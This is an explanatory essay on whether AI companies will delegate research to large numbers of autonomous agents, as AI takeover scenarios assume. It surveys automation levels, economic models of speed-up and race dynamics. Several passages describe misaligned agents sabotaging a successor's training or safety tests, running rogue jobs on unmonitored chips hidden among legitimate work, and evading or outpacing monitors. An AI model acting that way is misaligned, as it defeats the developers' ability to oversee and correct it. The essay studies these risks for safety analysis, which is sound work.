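# Would AI developers hand research over to AI agents on the scale that takeover scenarios assume?

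## What takeover scenarios assume about AI researchers

In a hypothetical AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over institutions and resources that people now run, against those people's wishes. Many accounts of how this could happen begin inside an AI company whose models are good enough to do research. The company sets thousands of copies to work on building the next model, and eventually its staff can no longer follow what the copies do. If the copies are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developer did not intend, they can then tamper with the next model or use the company's computers for their own purposes.

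Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect competition to push developers to hand over their research until no people are involved. Sceptics expect cautious lawyers, unreliable agents, scarce computing power and the work of managing thousands of agents to slow this down. If the sceptics are right, one common route to takeover would be closed, or at least longer, and people would have more time to find out whether their models are safe. Other routes would remain, such as a model escaping from its servers while doing an ordinary job. Even if developers did hand over their research, a takeover would also require the agents to be misaligned and capable enough to succeed.

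### The work and the workers

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. If a training run crashes, a chatbot can guess at the cause, while an agent can open the logs, find the faulty line, fix it, restart the run and check on it an hour later. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so adding another thousand agents mostly requires enough computing power.

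AI R&D is the research and engineering by which companies make new AI models. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks it into more than sixty tasks. (O*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations; its descriptions of computer research are too vague to show which parts of the job AI has taken over.) The tasks fall into six groups:

- decide: choose a question and the experiments worth paying for
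- design: work out what to vary and what to measure
- build: write the code and assemble the data
- run: start the jobs and keep them healthy
- analyze: work out what the results mean
- communicate: tell the people who have to act on them

Some of these are harder than they sound. Running an experiment can mean just starting a program, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a large training run takes rules of thumb and interventions while it is under way. The list also describes research as people do it. Agents may not need to write each other memos, and Epoch AI concedes that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's.

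Most of the scenarios concern internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, partly because researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. Internal agents can also get access to the next model's training data and safety tests, which a customer's agent normally cannot. The end point of the process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *When AI builds itself* that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

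Many arrangements are possible between using no AI at all and that end point. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5, and Pistillo and colleagues use the same steps as automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The table shows one hypothetical experiment at each level. A researcher wants to know whether removing more near-duplicate web pages from the training data improves a small language model.

| Level | Role of AI | The duplicate-page experiment |
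|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | The researcher writes the filter, trains one model with it and one without, and compares them. |
| AL1 | Marginal: handy for lookups or polishing | A chatbot supplies the name of a standard method and tidies the write-up. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything | A model drafts the filter. The researcher corrects it line by line and launches both runs. |
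| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | An agent writes the filter and the training scripts. The researcher sets how strict the filter is and fits the pieces together. |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request | The researcher asks whether stricter filtering helps. An agent plans the comparison, runs it and reports. The researcher queries an odd result, then approves the conclusion. |
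| AL5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | An agent suspects that duplicates are hurting the model, tests the idea and changes the data for later runs. Nobody asked for this and nobody signs it off. |

For takeover scenarios, the step from AL4 to AL5 matters most because it removes human approval. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI says of its own, and they apply to individual tasks, so a company can be at AL4 for coding and AL1 for choosing research questions. A company-wide average can also mislead because, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, people may remain involved in most of a company's work while agents lead every task in one line of research.

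### Doing, reviewing and deciding

Delegation means having agents do what employees used to do. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into delegation of work, of review and of decisions. Work includes writing code and generating training data. Review includes checking the quality of plans and results, and watching for harmful behaviour. Companies already leave much of the watching to monitors, which are automated systems (usually other AI models) that read agents' activity and flag what looks wrong.

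Decisions come in two kinds. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or loosening the oversight of agents. A company could let agents choose all its small experiments and still require a person to approve spending a hundred million dollars on the result.

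How much that approval is worth depends on what the person knows. If agents wrote the plan, ran the tests and summarised the findings, the executive who signs has formally made the decision but may have contributed almost nothing to it. By Chan and colleagues' definition, an actor has oversight of AI R&D to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, so signing without understanding falls short of oversight.

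More delegation does not necessarily mean less oversight. Agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not tolerate. Automation could also free researchers' time for checking. But agents produce more code and run more experiments per day than people do, and all of that needs review. Chan and colleagues argue that automation could widen or narrow the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

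### How large a workforce

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month quantitative forecast about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a coding agent called Agent-3. The forecast equates this workforce with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. That is the labour of 1.5 million such coders at normal speed, or seven and a half for each running copy.

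Even so, OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research process hold progress back. OpenBrain also keeps its human engineers, in part because Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. A day of Agent-3's work takes people several days to verify, so they can now check only a small minority of it and leave much of the monitoring to weaker models, including the older Agent-2. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, which thinks at about 50 times human speed.

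In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested that a company that had automated all its research might have the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person. That equals a million researchers working at normal speed, which is close to the 1.5 million coders in *AI 2027*, although someone who can pick good experiments is worth more than someone who can only program them. Greenblatt's figure is in human equivalents, so it does not determine how many AI copies would be running.

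Greenblatt also suggested that the company might use perhaps a fifth of its computing power to run the AI workers, a fifth for large training runs and three-fifths for experiment compute, the computing power used to try out research ideas. Both this split and the likely effect on progress were openly speculative. Greenblatt's median guess was a twentyfold acceleration, and the 25th-percentile guess was barely any. In that slower case, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

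Two older scenarios also go from one capable model to a very large workforce of copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) extends the trend in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about five years ahead, to the point where it yields an automated AI researcher. Epoch AI objects that nobody knows how much compute it takes to match a top researcher, so the choice of endpoint rests on intuition. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario, a company trains a single model on a wide range of tasks, then sets a great many copies of it to work on research and development. The copies work too fast for the staff to keep up.

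*AI 2027* relies on a different trend, the growth in agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For coding tasks, it had been doubling every four months since 2024. If the trend kept speeding up, agents could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person years. Epoch AI objects that the test tasks leave out much of the job, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

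Both trends concern what agents can do, and even a perfect forecast of that would leave open how much a company will let them do. To explain why companies would hand over research, the scenarios mostly rely on the companies' wish to stay ahead of rivals.

### Four things to measure

Without their plots, the scenarios come down to four assumptions that somebody with access to a company's records could check.

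Takeover scenarios assume a large number of agents. One can count the agents running at once. Because agents can also run outside working hours, one can instead count agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent, and compare them with the days that employees work. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. *AI 2027* assumes 200,000, which is less than ten times as many, though this comparison does not account for the skill of each agent.

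Takeover scenarios also assume varying degrees of research autonomy, meaning that agents choose and carry out research without human direction, checking or approval. Agent-3 would rate AL4 or AL5 at building and much lower at deciding. Greenblatt's fully automated company needs close to AL5 in all six groups of tasks.

It is hard to measure how closely people check agents' work. The share of agents' activity that a person reads is simple to calculate, but review can still be good when that share is tiny, if the monitors catch what matters and pass it on to people. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose testing the monitors and the people together by planting flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both.

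Finally, the scenarios assume that agents have discretion over computing power and major decisions. Without computing power, an agent can do little with even a brilliant idea. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how much experiment compute agents may allocate without asking, and which decisions only a person may authorize. Some companies may be willing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track the share of AI R&D that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute, which would cover much of what Pistillo and colleagues want disclosed.

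The later stages of *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's automated company need all four assumptions. Cotra's scenario depends most on the number of copies, their autonomy and a staff that cannot keep up. Formal authority matters less, because people who rely on agents to know what is happening in the company are likely to approve what the agents suggest. Large numbers of autonomous agents would be enough for the acceleration that Aschenbrenner describes. Weak checking matters only for whether that acceleration ends with people losing control.

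Covert sabotage requires the least handover of research to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests that would have exposed the successor's faults, and each generation passes the problem on. They hold that such risks do not depend on recursive self-improvement. A few dozen agents could start the cycle without being given any authority, if they worked on the right data or tests and nobody caught them. Similarly, in the "rogue deployment" that worries Greenblatt, agents take computing power rather than being given it, and use the company's chips without any monitoring. Using agents on a large scale does make this easier, since an unauthorized job can be hidden more easily among a million legitimate ones.

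Evidence on the four assumptions will therefore affect some scenarios more than others. If there turn out to be too few chips to run 200,000 useful agents, the timetable of *AI 2027* becomes much less plausible, but sabotage by a few dozen agents working on safety tests remains about as likely as before. Evidence that reviewers reliably catch planted flaws would count against both.

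## Economic models of what delegation gains

The more a company expects agents to speed up its research, the more tempted it will be to hand the research over to them. In most economic models, agents that work 30 times faster than people speed up research as a whole by much less than 30 times. The overall speedup depends on what work people still do and how badly researchers need more chips.

### The steps that people keep

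The simplest model comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose agents can do a share p of a project s times faster than people. The other share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the agents' share now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 80 of a project's 100 working hours at 30 times human speed, those 80 hours shrink to 2 hours and 40 minutes. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 22.7 hours, a speed-up of about 4.4. Infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up only to 5. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same calculation to science in general and finds that making 40% of the work 90 times faster makes the whole only about 65% faster.

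The formula also shows why a company that has delegated 80% of its research will want to delegate the rest. The table assumes that the company does its projects one after another in a 2,000-hour working year.

| Hours that people keep, out of 100 | Length of project (hours) | Speed-up | Projects per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 22.7 | 4.4 | 88 |
| 15 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 112 |
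| 10 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 154 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 245 |
| 0 | 3.3 | 30 | 600 |

Suppose the last five hours are an expert's review of the results. When people did all the work, dropping the review would have let the company finish 21 projects a year instead of 20. Once agents do everything else, keeping the review means the company finishes 355 fewer projects a year than it would without it. The review takes no longer than it used to, but the agents could do far more in that time. The company could let them start the next project while the expert reads, but one expert can still review only 400 projects a year. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues list financial cost among the reasons a company might forgo oversight it is able to perform.

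This arithmetic counts review only as lost time, but a reviewer who catches a broken experiment before it wastes a week of chip time may save more hours than the review takes. The table also assumes that agents do the last five hours of work as fast as the first eighty, although people probably keep the steps that agents do worst. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) therefore makes the gain depend on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share can also change. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage for every 1% advance in technology, which would move a company down the table over time.

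### Adding computing power

AI researchers also need chips on which to test their ideas, and hiring more agents does not supply them. Economists handle this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour, K is experiment compute, Y is the pace of progress in algorithms and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so good researchers can make up for missing chips, perhaps by designing smaller experiments. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits Y, however much labour is added. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a·L^(1 − a), which economists call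 Cobb–Douglas.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labour rises to 30 while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9. This is the same result as Amdahl's law gives when half the job is sped up 30-fold. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 30, or about 5.5. At an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5·√30)², or about 10.5. The table adds two elasticities below 1 that matter in the dispute over compute.

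| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 30 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 5.5 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 10.5 | no ceiling |

Equal weights may overstate the gain from delegation. If a company minimises its costs, the weight on labour equals labour's share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labour, the gain at an elasticity of 1 falls from the 5.5 in the table to 3.1. Agents also run on chips. If they took a fifth of the chips that the company had been using for experiments, the gain with equal weights would fall from 5.5 to 4.9.

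### Can labour replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if it can substitute one for the other, but will change its mix very little if it can't. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to chip prices across 27 yearly observations. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute.

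Larger models may need larger experiments, so a fixed amount of compute may yield less knowledge each year. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute used for its training runs. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

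The two results disagree because the price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it became cheaper, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so fast, but companies spent a growing share on them too, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

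Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The first estimate uses raw compute. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it enormously. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way, and the lower figure implies that labour and compute are complements. Writing later with Cunningham and colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomized amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask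 managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Others have taken the elasticity from estimates for other parts of the economy. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that even unlimited researchers could make progress only about six times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rejects the comparison. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers could become smarter and think faster. A ceiling of six also seems too low to Forethought because trillions of superhuman researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones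 early and optimise every piece of training software, while a washing-machine factory offers few such savings. Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, though it concedes that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

An earlier Forethought report noted that better algorithms have reduced the compute experiments need, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run more of them as its software improved. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve frontier training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run would not change. Forethought had already considered the objection that this number is fixed, and replied that the number has fallen over the past decade while progress in algorithms has not slowed. That is a good point, but total compute grew quickly throughout the decade. Cunningham and colleagues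 cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped mostly at large scale. If so, the progress may have depended on the growth in chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question open. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed in January 2026 that experts start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works, so new evidence on automation may not resolve their disagreement.

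Much of this dispute is about extreme outcomes, such as software alone multiplying effective training compute by 100,000 within a year, to which Forethought gives a 10–40% chance. A company needs far smaller gains to find delegation worthwhile. With 30 times the labour, progress is 4.1 times as fast if the elasticity is at the bottom of Forethought's range, and 3.2 times as fast if it is roughly the manufacturing figure. Either would be a large advantage over a rival that did not delegate. The incentive to delegate mostly disappears if the elasticity is 0.5 or lower, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is the main evidence that it could be.

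### Faster researchers or more of them

Thirty times the labour could mean the same researchers working 30 times as fast, or 30 times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates the two. (Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model.) A serial labour acceleration of 4 means AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything, meetings included, four times as fast. A parallel acceleration of 4 means it is worth as much as having four times as many employees with the same skills. Redwood Research considers the parallel kind much less useful.

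Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why. Two factories make twice as many robots as one, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some steps must also wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI, the longest wait is usually for training. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although a company could keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

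AI agents can share code and experiment logs immediately, and a new copy doesn't need years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody knows how many agents can usefully work on a problem at once. To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when they begin to duplicate one another's work.

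The answer matters because the potential workforce is so large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. This assumes that agents as good as top experts would need no more computing power to run than current ones, and that OpenAI would use none of its chips to serve customers. The gain would also come mostly from having more researchers working at once, and they would all have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for their experiments.

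### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released Thomas Kwa's analysis of what this implies for research (METR, 2026). Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that agents help only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

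Other elasticities give almost the same overall gain, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, so researchers would cut coding to about a sixth of their day. For code output still to rise eightfold, agents must have made coding 23 times faster, and the overall gain is 2.7. At an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend five-sixths of the day on code. A speed-up of less than five would then be enough, and the overall gain is 2.9.

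These estimates assume that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, which is Kwa's rough central figure, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain falls to a factor of about 2.1. Agents may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may be writing code because it has become fun. Kwa still estimates a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree.

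Even if researchers really are 2.5 times as productive, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because their chips are no faster. Redwood Research estimates the pace of algorithmic progress as (serial labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. It also attributes a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Doubling overall progress therefore requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast (two-thirds of 2.5, plus one-third, is 2), which means speeding up serial labour about 5.3 times. Kwa's estimate of 3.5 is lower mainly because it is for doubling R&D output, excluding larger training runs.

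Anthropic's estimate is far higher. Its report on Mythos Preview used a staff survey to estimate a productivity gain of about fourfold, and put the gain needed to double the rate of progress at around fortyfold. Redwood Research doubts both numbers. Its best guess for the actual serial acceleration was about 1.55-fold, and its formula implies that a true fortyfold acceleration would make progress more than five times faster.

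The gap depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and estimates that doubling progress would then require an acceleration of about 3.7 or 21, respectively. The required acceleration would reach 40 if the exponent were about 0.25. The estimates could also be compatible if the survey recorded a general impression of usefulness rather than a speed-up in Redwood's sense. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its figure.

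### Gains that compound

The gain described so far happens once, when a company delegates and its research speeds up by some multiple. But faster research also produces better agents, which speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In their rough calibration, algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, and each 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive (1 / 0.065 ≈ 15).

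Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's fourfold gain were real and had occurred entirely over those 16 points, it would be 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they find that the return per point has been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

Chan, Winter and colleagues consider how progress after full automation would depend on r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the AI workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If these estimates held, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling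 time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

That forecast ignores any shortage of compute or data, and for two of the three fields the plausible range for r extends well below 1. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. If r exceeds 1, a company that automates a few months before its rivals could widen its lead, and models of races between companies start from that possibility.

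### The missing cost

In all of these models, delegating research uses a company's chips and money, but none includes a stolen model, a sabotaged training run or a lawsuit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the developer divides labour and compute to maximise research output, and that a profit-maximising company would do this. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that companies actually give it, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people employed, but they leave the decision to automate for future work.

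In the table for Amdahl's law, dropping the last five hours of human review raises output from 245 projects a year to 600. Suppose that one unreviewed project in 10,000 ends in a disaster that the reviewer would have prevented. The company would then expect a disaster about once every 17 years, and the review would be worth keeping only if each disaster set research back by about ten years. At one project in 100, the company would expect six disasters a year, and the review would be worth keeping if each one set research back by a little over five weeks.

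## Arguments about competition and corporate restraint

A company can use agents for most of its research and still have people check the work and make the decisions. Those who expect this supervision to disappear mostly argue that a company that waits for people will lose to a rival that doesn't. Those who expect it to last reply that badly supervised agents make expensive mistakes, which companies will pay to avoid.

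### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the worry about rivals into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

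Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to

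s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins. This is s = Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

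| Lead | Leader's safety at enmity 0.25 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about precautions in general and did not apply their model to human supervision. If "safety" in the model is read as the amount of human supervision a company keeps, a lead of 1 equals all the time a rival could save by dropping supervision.

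This means that faster agents can reduce the leader's safety even if it stays the same number of projects ahead. Suppose a race consists of 100 projects, each with five hours of human review, and the leader is four projects ahead. Dropping all review would save a rival 500 hours. If people also do the rest of the work and a project takes 100 hours, the leader is 400 hours ahead, a lead of 0.8. At an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain complete safety. Once agents do everything except the review at 30 times human speed, a project takes 8.2 hours. Being four projects ahead then amounts to only 33 hours, a lead of about 0.07, and the leader's safety falls to about 0.13, so it can no longer keep the full review.

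More teams raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the overall chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Knowledge of capabilities also adds to the risk. With two teams, the chance would fall from 42% to zero if neither knew anyone's capability, including its own. This is a problem for proposals that companies publish how much research they have delegated, since rivals would read the figures too. Pistillo and colleagues would also accept confidential reports to governments, which would mostly avoid this problem.

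### Testing the model's assumptions

These probabilities are not forecasts, because the model sets the chance of success equal to s, so a team with safety of 0.4 has a 60% chance of disaster by definition. A real company might drop half its checks at almost no risk if those checks were ineffective. The model is more useful for showing what changes the level of supervision. In the model, supervision shrinks when leads are short, when rivals mind losing to each other, and when skipping checks saves a lot of time.

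The model also has a single winner. In today's market, several companies sell similar AI models, and the runner-up still has customers. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and safety is high. But Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that, once AI models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will act as if there were one winner, even if it is wrong.

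Another assumption is that a disaster hurts every team equally. This fits an AI takeover but not a ruined training run, which mostly hurts the company responsible. Suppose the runner-up would get a payoff of 0.5 whether the leader succeeded or failed. Overtaking would then be worthwhile only if the runner-up could win with safety above 0.5. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader could keep safety at 0.7 instead of 0.4. Companies therefore have much more reason to be careful about failures they would suffer alone.

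The model has no customers, regulators or worried employees to punish carelessness before the race is over, and its precautions only slow a team down. In practice, some reviews save more time than they take, and a race gives developers no reason to drop those.

### Human steps as bottlenecks

Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe how the pressure would work inside a company. As agents take over more of the work, the steps that people keep increasingly limit its overall speed (Amdahl's law), and competition makes that delay hard to accept. As evidence of the bottleneck, they cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

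Agents spend 80% of session time waiting for people. Removing the waits would shorten sessions by that much, but might speed up research much less, because an idle session uses few resources and its user may be busy with several others. A rival could still gain considerably by answering its agents faster or letting them answer their own questions.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue more cautiously that if agents can automate a company's workflows, market pressure may drive it to delegate most of its software research. They count most research and engineering as automated once giving up agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Few companies would give up their agents voluntarily while their rivals kept theirs. But a company can keep its agents and still supervise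 them, so this shows only that delegating work would be hard to reverse.

The bottleneck argument is strongest for frequent checks, such as reviewing every code change, and much weaker for rare decisions. If a large training run takes three months, two days of deliberation beforehand add about 2% to the total time. Pistillo and colleagues describe decisions as the least delegated part of AI R&D, with senior staff and safety committees still approving the most consequential steps, but think companies may soon hand over decisions as well. This is easy to believe for the choice of experiments, since agents that have to ask before every small experiment will spend much of their time waiting. But companies approve major releases only occasionally, so they would need a reason other than speed to let agents approve them.

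### Deferring to AIs in a hurry

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a developer that lets AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, and also make the strategic decisions. It predicts that avoiding this will become uncompetitive, and that "control", meaning safeguards that hold even if the AIs are working against their developer, will become infeasible once AIs are capable enough.

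A careful developer with a short lead then has only bad options. It can keep people in charge and fall behind, which leaves the outcome to somebody less careful. It can continue under human supervisors who no longer understand the work. Or it can hand over to AIs that are barely capable enough for the job, since weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming against it. Redwood Research would much prefer that the developer buy more time. If the developer can't, Redwood thinks a rushed handover is probably the best strategy available, though it warns of "huge risks" and gives no argument for this view.

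The plan depends on the AIs starting out aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. Redwood tentatively estimates an above 90% chance that the AIs would manage the risks if they had a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats. Getting that good start is the hard part, and for most of the post Redwood assumes that scheming has been dealt with separately.

If Redwood is right, cautious leadership will not necessarily keep people in charge. In the race model, a bigger lead always increases safety, but a developer following Redwood's advice would use part of its lead to prepare for the handover, then hand over to the AIs and leave them the rest. Slowing the whole field would be another option. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement in which senior figures at several leading companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing automated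 AI development.

### Why poor control may be bad business

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will adopt AI gradually and keep it under control, as they did with electricity. They expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly, the owner would not trust it with another errand, much less with running a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this restraint to come mainly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They also expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of specifying tasks for AI systems and controlling those systems.

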